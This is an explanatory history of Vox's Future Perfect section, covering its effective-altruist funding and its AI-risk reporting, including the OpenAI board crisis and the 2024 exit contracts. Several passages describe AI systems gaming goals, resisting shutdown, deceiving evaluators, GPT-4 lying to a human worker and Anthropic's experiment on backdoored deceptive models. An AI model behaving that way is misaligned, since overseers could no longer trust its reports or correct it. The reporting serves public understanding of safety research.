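# Vox's Future Perfect under editor Bryan Walsh, 2022 to 2025

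## How Future Perfect worked when Bryan Walsh took over

Future Perfect is a section of the American news site Vox that covers what its writers consider the world's largest problems, including extreme poverty, pandemics, factory farming and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Vox launched it on 15 October 2018 with a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. The section drew many of its subjects from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Bryan Walsh, a former foreign correspondent for Time, became its editor at the end of 2021, about a year before ChatGPT made AI a daily news story. Philanthropists still funded part of the work, and the section's two longest-serving writers, Dylan Matthews and Kelsey Piper, were effective altruists.

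### Why Vox founded it

Quartz traces effective altruism to the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, and then to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which gave the movement a formal structure in Britain in 2011. Its followers rank problems by their size and by how much an extra dollar or hour could do about them, so their priorities include malaria, caged hens and AI that has not yet been built.

Matthews and Ezra Klein, one of Vox's founders, had been arguing about news priorities since they both worked at the Washington Post. In *Future Perfect: a year of coverage*, her October 2019 talk to effective altruists, Piper recalled that Matthews would ask whether some piece of Senate procedure was really important, and Klein would reply that if they covered what was important, they would write about nothing but malaria. Matthews gave a similar reason for the new section in Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's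 new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018). He said newspapers treated animal welfare as a subject for animal rights people, and rich donors like John Paul Getty gave to what they loved without asking where the money would do most good.

The Rockefeller Foundation provided $380,000 over 14 months, which paid for new writers and an editor and let Matthews leave the politics beat. In *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Piper said the foundation gave little editorial direction and set no page-view targets, though many departments at Vox had traffic targets. Piper estimated that about 10,000 people would reliably read almost anything the section published, including its articles on global development, while a piece on the backlash against plant-based meat reached 2.5 million in a few days.

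Effective altruism shaped the section's daily work as well as its general idea. Piper looked for stories on effective altruist forums and chat groups, sent her editor about three ideas on most days, and published around four articles a week. But the founders avoided a name like "Effective Altruism Vox", partly because Vox wanted its independence and partly because the movement did not want to be held responsible for the section's mistakes. Future Perfect also covered topics that effective altruists mostly ignored, such as what Jeff Bezos was doing with his money.

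### Piper's case for worrying about AI

*Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) defines an existential risk as anything that could cause human extinction or the irreversible decline of civilization. Effective altruists came to count AI among these risks because of the possible consequences of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Their main technical concern is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

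Piper explained all this to a general audience in *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, which Vox published on 21 December 2018. Her editor began the piece by writing down about ten questions that an intelligent outsider would ask, such as why nobody could just turn the AI off. The finished article answers nine questions in more than 5,000 words.

Piper's argument starts from small failures. A programmer gives a learning system a measurable goal, and the system finds a way to score well without doing what the programmer wanted. In one experiment, researchers tried to teach simulated creatures to jump by measuring how far their "feet" rose above the ground. The creatures grew into tall poles and did flips. Piper then cites *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which holds that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gather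 resources, improve itself and resist shutdown, even if nobody programs it to be malicious. A chess program that could see how to get more computing power would have a reason to take it, because the extra power would help it win more games. If it could foresee somebody switching it off mid-game, it would have a reason to stop them.

Piper argued that speed makes this worse. An AI that was poor at everything except building AI systems could build a better engineer, which could build a better one again, so a system might go from behind humans to far ahead of them before anyone had adjusted. A sufficiently capable system would predict an attempt to turn it off and behave reassuringly, or send copies of itself elsewhere over the internet. Careful developers would also remain at risk from the least careful one. Piper cited an estimate that about 50 people in the world then worked full time on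 technical AI safety.

Piper included some sceptics' views. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had denied that experts saw superintelligence as a threat, and other doubters pointed to self-driving cars, which were still mediocre after billions of dollars of spending. Piper told Wiblin that she had tried to counter the suspicion that the whole idea was a Silicon Valley fantasy by stressing how many of the worried researchers worked in universities, and by tying the distant danger to present ones. If a parole algorithm already produces racially skewed results, a more powerful system built by the same methods could fail in the same way on a larger scale.

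That link made the article persuasive, but it was also the least supported part of the argument. A program that cheats at a video game is good evidence that designers specify goals badly, and much weaker evidence that a stronger program would seize resources in the real world. For that step, Piper had Omohundro's reasoning and, in 2018, little observation beyond glitches in games. She also overreached when she wrote that "most experts in the AI field" saw a much larger risk of human extinction from AI than from climate change, because she supported this with the opinion of people who study existential risks, a different and far smaller group. Still, she concluded only that the technology was moving fast, the open questions were serious, and research should begin before anyone knew the answers. She held this position when Walsh became editor.

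### Walsh and his team

Walsh had come to the same subjects through his earlier work as a journalist and author. He spent 15 years at Time, first as a correspondent in Hong Kong and Tokyo, then as an environment writer in New York, and finally as international editor. He then co-founded and edited OneZero, a science and technology publication on Medium, and later wrote a twice-weekly newsletter on the future for Axios. In 2019 he published *End Times: A Brief Guide to the End of the World*. *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving* (Roush, 2026) describes the book as treating AI as one existential risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Future Perfect had treated AI in much the same way.

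Walsh must have started at Future Perfect in the last weeks of 2021, which made 2022 his first full year. On 13 December 2021, Ahmed (2021) reported in *Axios correspondent Walsh departs* that he had left Axios. Vox's editor-in-chief, Swati Sharma, wrote in a staff announcement (2023) that he had joined "as the Future Perfect Editor in 2021". An early version of the *Future Perfect* entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, also lists him on the team as of December 2021.

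On 11 May 2023, Vox made Walsh editorial director over the Future Perfect, technology, climate and world teams (Ahmed, 2023, *Walsh and Estes take on new editorial roles at Vox*). Most of the events people remember the section's AI reporting for came after that promotion, when he was also overseeing three other teams.

By August 2022 the team had nine members, according to the EA Forum: Walsh, Izzie Ramirez, Kenny Torrella, Sigal Samuel, Matthews, Piper, Muizz Akhtar, Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg and Siobhan McDonough. Matthews was lead writer, and Vox's *Dylan Matthews* page lists his subjects as global health, pandemic prevention, anti-poverty policy, economics and disputes about philanthropy. Torrella covered the meat and dairy industries. Samuel, who had come from the Atlantic in early 2019, wrote about the ethics of AI, among other subjects. The team had no AI desk. Piper came closest to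 being an AI specialist, but a 2024 version of Vox's *Kelsey Piper* page says she also covered climate change, vaccines and factory farms. The team's big project in Walsh's first spring was *Pandemic-Proof*, a series on preparing for the next outbreak.

### Who paid, and the Bankman-Fried grant

The Rockefeller Foundation did not renew its grant. Piper told an audience in 2019 that the foundation was not especially unhappy, but that the section had been a stretch from its usual work. Vox earned advertising revenue from Future Perfect's articles and looked for other donors to cover the rest of the section's costs. The EA Forum's list of major donors includes James McClave in 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators in 2020 and 2021, and the BEMC Foundation from 2021 to 2023.

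In August 2022, Building a Stronger Future, the family foundation of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, also awarded Future Perfect $200,000 for a reporting project planned for 2023. Bankman-Fried was effective altruism's most prominent backer and had promised to give away his wealth, which at one point exceeded $22 billion, according to Fortune (2022). He had also led a $580 million funding round for Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021, according to the EA Forum's entry on the company.

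His exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022 after sending billions of dollars of customers' money to his hedge fund. Matthews told readers about the grant in an article on the philosophical errors behind the collapse. He said the project was on pause and that, under the grant's terms, Future Perfect owned its content and kept editorial control. Returning the money, he said, was "more complicated than just giving it back", since nobody could be sure it would reach the victims. Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed* called the article an arrogant defence of effective altruism and asked Vox what it had done with the money. On 19 December a Vox spokesperson replied that the section had spent $14,000 before news of the suspected fraud and would hand over the remaining $186,000 "if and when a restitution fund is created".

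ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom with a much larger Bankman-Fried grant, took a firmer position, announcing a day later that it would return the $1.6 million it had received and cut its ties with the foundation (ProPublica, 2022). Matthews had a fair point about where returned money might go, but Vox's promise depended on somebody else setting up a fund and came more than a month after the collapse.

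### Whether such a section could be impartial

The grant drew attention to an objection that critics could have raised from the start. A section that takes money, staff and story ideas from one movement is badly placed to judge whether that movement's causes deserve the attention they get. Much of the evidence comes from Piper's own statements. She joined Vox "for EA reasons". She doubted that a newspaper's AI desk would do any good unless the paper hired people with a background in the movement. Her first measure of whether Future Perfect was doing good was the roughly $250,000 that GiveWell's donors in 2018 had credited to Vox. Sources noticed the sympathy too. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, two of whose researchers appear in Piper's 2018 explainer, posted a notice about the explainer under the headline *CHAI Influences Vox Article* (2018).

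In reply, Vox points to its editorial independence and its disclosures. Piper's author page in 2024 stated that the section made all editorial decisions separately from fundraising. In site-wide guidelines in force by July 2026, Vox's editors promise to disclose any current grant or investment relationship with a company they write about, and never to remove an article at a funder's request (Vox, 2026). Disclosure also became relevant to AI coverage for commercial reasons when Vox's parent company signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024. Future Perfect's writers did make such disclosures. Piper noted in her explainer that she had given money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the AI safety groups it discussed. In Vox's *Want to help animals?* (2025), Samuel recommended animal charities and told readers that Animal Charity Evaluators had helped fund the section since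 2020. Piper also seems not to have feared offending a funder, since days after FTX went bankrupt she published an interview with Bankman-Fried, conducted over direct messages, about what he had done.

The rules have gaps, though. Under the 2026 guidelines, staff should not donate to causes that could compromise their coverage, but the 2024 statement on Piper's page let Future Perfect's writers cover organisations they had given to if they disclosed the donation. The difference matters in practice for people who give on principle, such as Piper, who as a student pledged 30 percent of her lifetime income. Disclosing a funder's name also doesn't tell readers what the funder owns. Adam Johnson (2025) made this complaint in *How Vox's new Silicon Valley-funded 'Abundance' vertical aligns with Silicon Valley's political priorities*, about a different Vox project, on economic growth, funded by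 the Arnold Foundation. Johnson granted that Vox named the foundation under every article, but objected that readers also needed to know that its founder, John Arnold, sat on Meta's board and had an interest in cheap power for data centres. The same reasoning applies to Bankman-Fried, whose stake in Anthropic was more relevant to readers of AI coverage than his foundation's name.

Piper saw part of the difficulty in 2019, when she said that Future Perfect would probably refuse money from the Centre for Effective Altruism or from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work (later renamed Coefficient Giving, and Walsh's employer from August 2026). She said such funding would make readers, and perhaps the writers themselves, feel less free. She also said the section would report it if GiveWell turned out to be buying yachts. Within a year, Future Perfect was taking money from Animal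 Charity Evaluators, which was nearly as close to the section as the two funders she had named. Piper had used its staff as sources for an article on which animal campaigns work.

Money probably explains less of the AI coverage than critics suppose. Piper expected that without grants the section would have written more about AI and plant-based meat, because those subjects drew readers, and less about global health. Rules about grants also don't address a reporter's sympathy with effective altruism. In the same talk, Piper worried that publicity about AI could backfire. The public might accept the simple story that reckless companies need regulating, and miss the harder point that any developer, public or private, would run into technical problems that regulation does not solve. She asked effective altruists to email her when an article seemed likely to do harm. Reporters on every beat hear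 from their sources, but she was inviting the movement to comment on the effects of her coverage as well as its accuracy.

She defended this by comparing Future Perfect to the sports desk, which assumes that its readers care about sport. Future Perfect assumed that its readers cared about the most important questions in the world. The comparison works well for malaria, since nobody disputes that malaria kills people, but less well for AI, because a large part of the story was whether the danger was real.

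## Reporting on AI risk from 2022 to the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Piper wrote about the hostility between two groups of AI researchers. One group worked on alignment and the other on AI ethics, mainly privacy and bias, such as an algorithm that sets a lower credit limit for a woman than for an otherwise identical man. Piper argued that both were studying the same problem at different scales, because in both cases people were handing decisions to systems that nobody fully understood or could audit. She pointed out that climate researchers who study today's heat waves do not accuse colleagues who model worst-case scenarios of wasting their time.

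Häggström (2024), in an essay on the quarrel, recalls the computer scientist Scott Aaronson telling a Texas audience that the two communities "despise each other". An EA Forum reply that borrowed Piper's headline, *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, agreed that the communities should cooperate but rejected her reason. It argued that a biased lending model does a limited kind of damage, whereas a powerful system pursuing the wrong goal could do almost anything. It also cited a mathematical result that fairness to groups and fairness to individuals can conflict. That weakens Piper's parallel, since a bank could understand its lending model perfectly and still have to choose between two kinds of unfairness.

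### Why capable systems might be harder to control

Piper's longest AI article of the year, *AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating* (2022), appeared in November, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It updated her 2018 explainer to account for language models. GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, wrote most of the opening paragraph.

Her argument begins with how engineers build these systems. Developers improve a deep learning model by making it bigger and training it for longer on more data, without needing to know why this works. Models can therefore become more capable while people's understanding of them stays the same or even declines, because larger models are harder to inspect.

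Training adds a second difficulty, because developers reward behaviour that looks good to them. Piper cited a report by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, on where this might lead. A capable system would learn to look as desirable as possible to its developers and to ignore what they intended whenever that earned more reward, so it could pass their tests without sharing their aims.

Piper then explained why a slightly wrong goal could do great damage, using a description by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. If the state of the world depends on *n* variables and a system's objective mentions only *k* of them, the system will often push the others to extreme values when that improves its score. For example, a program that maximises a factory's output, and whose objective doesn't mention the river outside, will allow any amount of pollution for a little more output.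 The more capable the program, the more of these trades it finds. Finally, Joseph Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, contrasted AI with older technologies. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not resist the people cleaning it up, as a capable agent might.

For evidence, Piper asked GPT-3 to play an AI bent on taking over humanity and to put its "real thoughts" in brackets. It offered to help struggling readers at a school, then added in brackets that it could use the children's data to learn how to control people. Piper made clear that she had given the model this role. She was less careful with a survey from that summer, in which 48 percent of the machine learning researchers who responded saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example. A few lines later she wrote as if nearly half of researchers had given those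 odds for extinction itself. An admiring EA Forum post, *New AI risk intro from Vox*, pointed out a smaller exaggeration. Piper wrote that professors were "tearing their hair out" over AI essays, but her source described only what chatbots could do in theory.

Piper's 2022 argument was better than the 2018 version because it explained how ordinary training might produce a system that misleads its developers. But at the time nobody had shown a model developing lasting goals of its own through such training, and Piper relied on two analysts at the same grant-maker for that step.

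### What competition does to caution

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, launched a search engine built on OpenAI's technology and announced that "the race starts today". Piper responded with *Are we racing toward AI catastrophe?* (2023). She thought most researchers would stop if they saw alarming signs in the laboratory, but a company deciding when to release a product also has to think about its rivals. Google held nearly 93 percent of the search market, so there was a great deal to win, and every safety check gave a competitor time to release first. A company under that pressure will be tempted to reuse the safety methods that worked on its last, weaker model. Piper compared this to a parent who just asks a 3-year-old whether he has misbehaved, because the parent can always tell when he is lying, and then finds that the same method fails when he is a teenager.

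The example of the teenager also weakens Piper's faith in researchers, because they can stop only for warning signs they can see. Her account of the companies' incentives was stronger, and Future Perfect soon reported a good example. An Anthropic engineer told Matthews that the company had built a model as capable as ChatGPT by May 2022 but had not released it because it considered it unsafe. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and the race between AI companies began despite Anthropic's restraint.

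One partial remedy was to have outsiders test a model before its release. In March 2023 Piper described how the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had done this with OpenAI's GPT-4. Beth Barnes, who led the work, explained in *Crash Testing GPT-4* that her team was looking for models that might try to seize power on their own, rather than ones that might help a person do harm. By OpenAI's account, GPT-4 failed to copy itself or gather resources unaided, though it got a human worker to solve an "I am not a robot" puzzle by falsely claiming to have poor eyesight. OpenAI had invited these tests, and no law required it to repeat them.

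### Samuel's case for slowing down

On 20 March 2023, Samuel concluded that if the companies were building something that might destroy humanity, they could build it more slowly or not at all. People who worried about AI had been discussing this among themselves for months. In an August 2022 essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander made fun of how well safety researchers got on with the companies, imagining a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties. Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, then made the case for slowing down at length in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, and Samuel took many of her own answers from Grace.

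*The case for slowing down AI* reports Cotra's comparison of AI with the early months of Covid-19. In her example, AI that can automate the work behind science and the economy is 20 years away. Companies could make the progress in a two-year burst now, pause for 18 years and then have the burst, or improve their systems gradually over the whole period. Cotra preferred gradual improvement for the same reason that health officials wanted to flatten the curve of infections. A hospital can treat many patients over a year who would overwhelm it in a week. The long pause is dangerous because computers would keep getting faster, so the burst at the end might be even quicker than one today.

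The comparison shows that speed matters separately from the date of arrival, but it does not show how to control the speed. Cotra's ideal was to halt work on more powerful AI for five to ten years, take a small step, and wait again. Someone would have to keep each step small, or the companies would come out of the wait with a decade of better chips and repeat the second scenario.

Samuel took up three objections, including the claim that technology is unstoppable. She answered that claim with cases in which people had stopped it. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Biologists paused early work on recombinant DNA, and hardly anyone has pursued human cloning. These examples refute the claim, but they are weaker evidence that AI can be stopped because, as Samuel acknowledged, medicine has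 review boards and a tradition of caution, and AI had neither. AI's market would also be worth over $100 billion by 2030, by one estimate. She therefore proposed changing the incentives through regulation, public shaming of reckless work, limits on publishing, and cheap computing power for universities, though the cheap computing power might speed the field up. The physicist Leo Szilard, her historical model for secrecy, is also an awkward example because he persuaded some colleagues to keep quiet about nuclear fission, then feared that Germany would build a bomb and urged President Roosevelt to start an American programme.

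Szilard's reversal raises the objection about China. Samuel quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who said that AI is a general technology like electricity, so it makes little sense to ask who will get it first. Samuel did not mention that Toner also sat on OpenAI's board. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, told Samuel that China might move more slowly than the United States because its government would not welcome an unpredictable chatbot. For readers who still believed in the race, Samuel offered Grace's argument that safety work spreads to rivals.

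In an example with invented numbers, two countries have equal chances of winning, and whichever wins runs a 40 percent risk of disaster. One slows down to work on safety, which halves its own risk to 20 percent but cuts its chance of winning to 40 percent. The rival copies half of the improvement, so its risk drops to 30 percent. The overall risk falls from 40 to 26 percent, even though the careful country is now more likely to lose. This result depends on the rival adopting the safety methods. The argument also won't persuade anyone who fears a Chinese victory about as much as a disaster, and the Microsoft executive who told Samuel that China would never slow down may have been such a person. Her fallback was to restrict China's access to advanced chips, which she admitted could make diplomacy harder.

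The last objection was that researchers must build advanced AI to learn how to make it safe, just as people with horses and carts could not have written rules for cars. Samuel replied that they could have thought of seat belts and of agreeing which side of the road to drive on. Her best answer was that the models of 2023 were already advanced and nobody could explain how they worked, which showed that safety researchers would have had plenty to do during a slowdown. But Grace's own list of objections includes a version that is harder to answer, in which developers get as close as they can to dangerous AI and only then stop to do the safety work. If some failures appear only in the most capable models, studying existing ones will not reveal them. Samuel did not address this argument, though Anthropic was founded on it.

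### Matthews at Anthropic

Matthews's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (17 July 2023) opens with an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, planning to make a model lie. His version of Claude, the company's chatbot, would appear to help users while secretly trying to say "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether the deception would survive standard training, in which developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned him not to assume that it would. In January 2024 Hubinger's team reported that deceptive behaviour they had deliberately built into models could survive such training.

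The experiment illustrates Anthropic's argument for its own existence. Kaplan told Matthews that a lack of access to the most advanced models was holding safety research back, and hardly anyone outside a rich company could build one. Jack Clark, another co-founder, added that politicians respond to dangers they can see in a working system. Matthews asked him whether this meant building a "super bomb" so that governments would regulate it. Clark said he wanted to show them the bomb was coming.

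Matthews also included skeptics' views. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, until recently a reporting fellow at Future Perfect, worried that a company with a reputation to maintain would feel pressure to release stronger models. David Krueger of Cambridge thought that testing could miss a system that was deceptive or whose failures were hard to provoke. Anthropic's leaders said that a company trailing OpenAI could not be driving a race, and Matthews replied that Coca-Cola behaves differently because Pepsi exists. He also examined the trust that would eventually choose three of Anthropic's five directors and would have no financial interest in the company's success. OpenAI had promised in its charter to stop competing with any careful rival that came close to AGI first and to help it instead, but Anthropic had made no such promise.

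He concluded that Anthropic's founders had chosen sensibly, given that Congress was unlikely to create a public laboratory, but that it was strange to leave such work to private investors. That is a fair judgment of the founders' options in 2021, but he left open his original question of whether the world was safer with another leading AI company in it. Fortune later called Anthropic's commercial success "profoundly ironic", since its founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought it put products ahead of safety.

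Matthews was unusually open about his own ties to Anthropic and those of Future Perfect's donors. He said he recognised several of the company's employees from effective altruist conferences, and that two of its investors, James McClave and Sam Bankman-Fried, had also given money to Future Perfect through their foundations.

### The case against talking about extinction

Days after Samuel's article on slowing down, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their largest models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. But it also angered researchers working on AI's effects on society, as *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google, and two co-authors replied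 that companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's writing and art as training data, and concentrating power in a few hands. They thought a letter about hypothetical future minds drew attention away from these harms.

Bender returned to the subject that summer in a post that OODA Loop excerpted. She contrasted "fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs' going rogue and destroying humanity" with "actual harms being done in the name of 'AI' now". She also criticized journalists' descriptions of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics as ahistorical.

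Other critics asked who gained from the fear. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* observed that Elon Musk and Bankman-Fried had both promoted the idea of an AI apocalypse, and that a cynic might see this as good publicity for them, though they might also believe the idea. The same suspicion applies to companies, because a firm that says its product could end the world also implies that the product is very powerful, and draws regulators' attention away from what it currently sells and towards future machines.

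Future Perfect replied that people did not have to choose, since slower development would help with both. Samuel gave the example of an Amazon hiring program that learned from the company's past choices and rejected women. The program did what its programmers had specified rather than what the company presumably wanted, which is the alignment problem on a small scale. As for publicity, Piper had already noted that decades before anyone had an AI company to promote, Alan Turing expected machines to take control.

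The reply is more convincing about the pace of development, where the two groups could want the same policy, than about money and political attention, which are limited. In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk did not make people less worried about present harms, but their subjects were not legislators or donors. The deeper disagreement is about the technology. Piper and Samuel treated language models as early versions of something that might one day escape human control, which Bender thought was a fantasy.

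Samuel's own writing gave some support to the sceptics. *Silicon Valley's vision for AI? It's religion, repackaged*, published on 7 September 2023, reduces the industry's creed to three steps: life as we know it may end soon, something must save us, and so we should bet everything on it. Samuel traced the hope of merging with machines to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who believed technology would help bring about the kingdom of God. She also found religious features in effective altruism, including prophets, canonical texts and tithing. In the version posted by Queen Mary University of London, the political theorist Elke Schwarz warns that people may excuse harm done for something they hold sacred.

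Mind Matters' *AI as Refashioned Religion* (2023) praised the article but quoted a Christian writer's objection that Christianity treats salvation as God's gift, while transhumanists expect to achieve immortality themselves. Samuel's history is a good reason to distrust the certainty of people who promise paradise through AI. It doesn't establish whether AI is dangerous, because a prediction can resemble the Book of Revelation and still be correct. The religious comparison persisted in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), where Émile Torres, who in 2017 had urged readers to take superintelligence seriously, said that visions of an AI apocalypse echo the final judgment.

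### Altman's five days out

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and had a duty to put humanity ahead of investors. On 17 November 2023 it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Within days nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back in charge by 22 November. CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) compared the episode to a satirical television series.

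Samuel explained the crisis in an article headlined *OpenAI's board may have been right to fire Sam Altman — and to rehire him, too*. She traced it to a conflict in OpenAI's founding purpose, which was both to build AI smarter than people and to make sure it benefited them. Her explanation followed naturally from Future Perfect's earlier work. Piper had written about how competition affects careful companies, and in May Clark had told Matthews that he was sceptical of corporate governance because companies' incentives, including Anthropic's, were "horrendously warped".

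Later accounts put more weight on Altman's conduct. Toner, one of the directors who had voted to fire him, said in a 2024 interview that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and had lied to other directors to push her out. The EA Forum post *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)* reproduces part of the interview. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, also concluded in *OpenAI #12* that Altman had misled directors about one another. This evidence suggests that the board acted because it distrusted Altman, not because it had seen a dangerous new system. Samuel was right about the tension in OpenAI's purpose, but it mattered here mainly because directors who could not trust the chief executive's reports could not check whether the company was being safe.

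Altman had told Bloomberg in June that the board's power to fire him was important. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord said in WIRED's *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." Toner and Tasha McCauley, the two directors associated with effective altruism, lost their seats, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board.

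## The OpenAI departures and exit agreements of May 2024

On 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI presented a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced they were leaving the company. Sutskever, its chief scientist, had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and then publicly regretted it. He and Leike led the superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI smarter than people. Sutskever wrote warmly about the company's future in his announcement, while Leike wrote only "I resigned."

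Future Perfect published two articles about OpenAI on Friday, 17 May, one by Samuel on why safety staff were leaving and one by Piper on why so few of them would talk about it. Piper reported on leaked contracts on 22 May, and the next day OpenAI was releasing most of its former employees from a lifelong promise not to criticise it.

### Why the safety staff left

In *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded*, Samuel, citing her sources, attributed Sutskever's departure to a loss of trust in Altman among safety-minded employees. At least five other such employees had resigned or lost their jobs since the board crisis. One source described "trust collapsing bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one". People online were instead asking "What did Ilya see?", on the theory that some frightening breakthrough had driven him out.

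Part of the complaint was that Altman had been raising money from governments such as Saudi Arabia's for a new chip-making company. Safety staff wondered why anyone who wanted to proceed carefully would rush to speed up the technology. The blogger Michael Tsai (2024), in *Sutskever and Leike Out at OpenAI*, replied that wanting chips is not a bad sign in itself. He had a point, since the superalignment team was also short of computing power.

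Samuel's main named source was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI and left in April. He told her he had joined hoping the company would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, and had gradually stopped believing it would. He had also refused to sign the exit papers. By his account, reported in The Decoder, that meant giving up equity equal to at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the sum at nearly $2 million. Confidentiality terms from when he was hired still limited what he could tell her.

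One named witness and several anonymous ones are thin evidence for judging Altman's character. The Decoder noted that most of the staff had backed him in November and that a law firm's investigation had since cleared him. It suggested that competition, or a change of mind about how near AGI was, could also explain a retreat from safety work. But according to Tech Brew's 2026 summary of New Yorker reporting, the investigation never produced a written report, which makes it weaker evidence than it seemed at the time. Since safety researchers were a small minority at OpenAI, they could also have lost faith in Altman while most of their colleagues still supported him.

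Leike posted an explanation on the day Samuel's article appeared. It supported her account of the company's priorities but did not mention Altman. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders "for quite some time" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. Altman agreed that there was more to do. In a longer statement, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would accept later release dates if safety work required them, but Mowshowitz found nothing in it that answered Leike.

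Later reporting supported Leike's account of the computing power. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. A team member told TechCrunch that the company often turned down requests for even a fraction of that. In 2026 the New Yorker reported that the team had received about 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. The two figures may be shares of different totals, because OpenAI's computing power grew quickly after 2023, but ten months of growth alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

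OpenAI dissolved the team within days of the resignations. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over Leike's responsibilities without a dedicated group, and the remaining members moved to other projects. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff who had worked on AI's long-term risks had left by August.

### How the exit papers worked

In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024), Piper reported that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing staff. Anyone who signed it promised not to criticise the company for the rest of their life, and even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. The promise covered opinions based on public information, so a former employee who told a friend that OpenAI's latest paper was poor might have broken it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already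 earned.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity called "profit participation units", which for many were worth more than their salaries. The documents employees received when they joined required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days, or OpenAI would cancel the units. Lawyers normally use that phrase to mean a simple waiver of legal claims, and nobody Piper interviewed had given the line much thought.

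When they left, employees discovered that OpenAI's general release was a long contract containing the secrecy and nondisparagement terms. Their joining paperwork, read literally, might have allowed them to hire a lawyer, draft a plain waiver and sign that instead. But in two cases Piper reviewed, OpenAI gave people only seven days to sign. When one asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another employee who asked for more time was warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

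One former employee refused to sign and found a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped talking about cancelling his units and told him that, unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers. Tender offers are organised sales of a private company's equity, and they were the only way OpenAI's staff could turn their units into money.

The threat to exclude former employees from tender offers could be as serious as the threat to cancel their equity. Suppose a departing employee has vested units worth $2 million on paper. If OpenAI lets her keep them but shuts her out of every tender offer, she cannot get any money for them until the company relents, lists its shares on a stock exchange or pays out profits, and it may never do any of these. A colleague with the same units who signs the exit agreement can sell at the next offer. OpenAI can still truthfully say that it has never cancelled anyone's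 vested equity.

The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. If a former employee would lose $2 million by being shut out for good, and she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that criticising OpenAI would lead to that, her expected loss from speaking is $500,000.

The agreements also made the silence of former staff weaker evidence that nothing was badly wrong at OpenAI. Mowshowitz observed that, until then, it had been reasonable to suppose that somebody who had left would have spoken up.

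### Altman's denial and his signature

Piper published the contracts on 22 May in *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees*. The contracts were hard to reconcile with what the company had been saying.

| Date | OpenAI's statement | What the papers contained |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May | A spokesperson said OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. | The joining papers cancelled the units of anyone who did not sign a release within 60 days. |
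| 18 May | Altman said there had been a provision about "potential equity cancellation", that he "did not know this was happening", and that staff had been fixing the forms for about a month. | Papers for the holding company that handled the equity, dated 10 April 2023, contained cancellation clauses and carried Altman's signature. |
| By 22 May | Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month before. | Kwon had signed a separation letter setting out the 60-day condition. |
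| 22 May | A spokesperson said former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price, wherever they worked. | OpenAI had told one former employee in writing that he could not join future sales unless he signed. |

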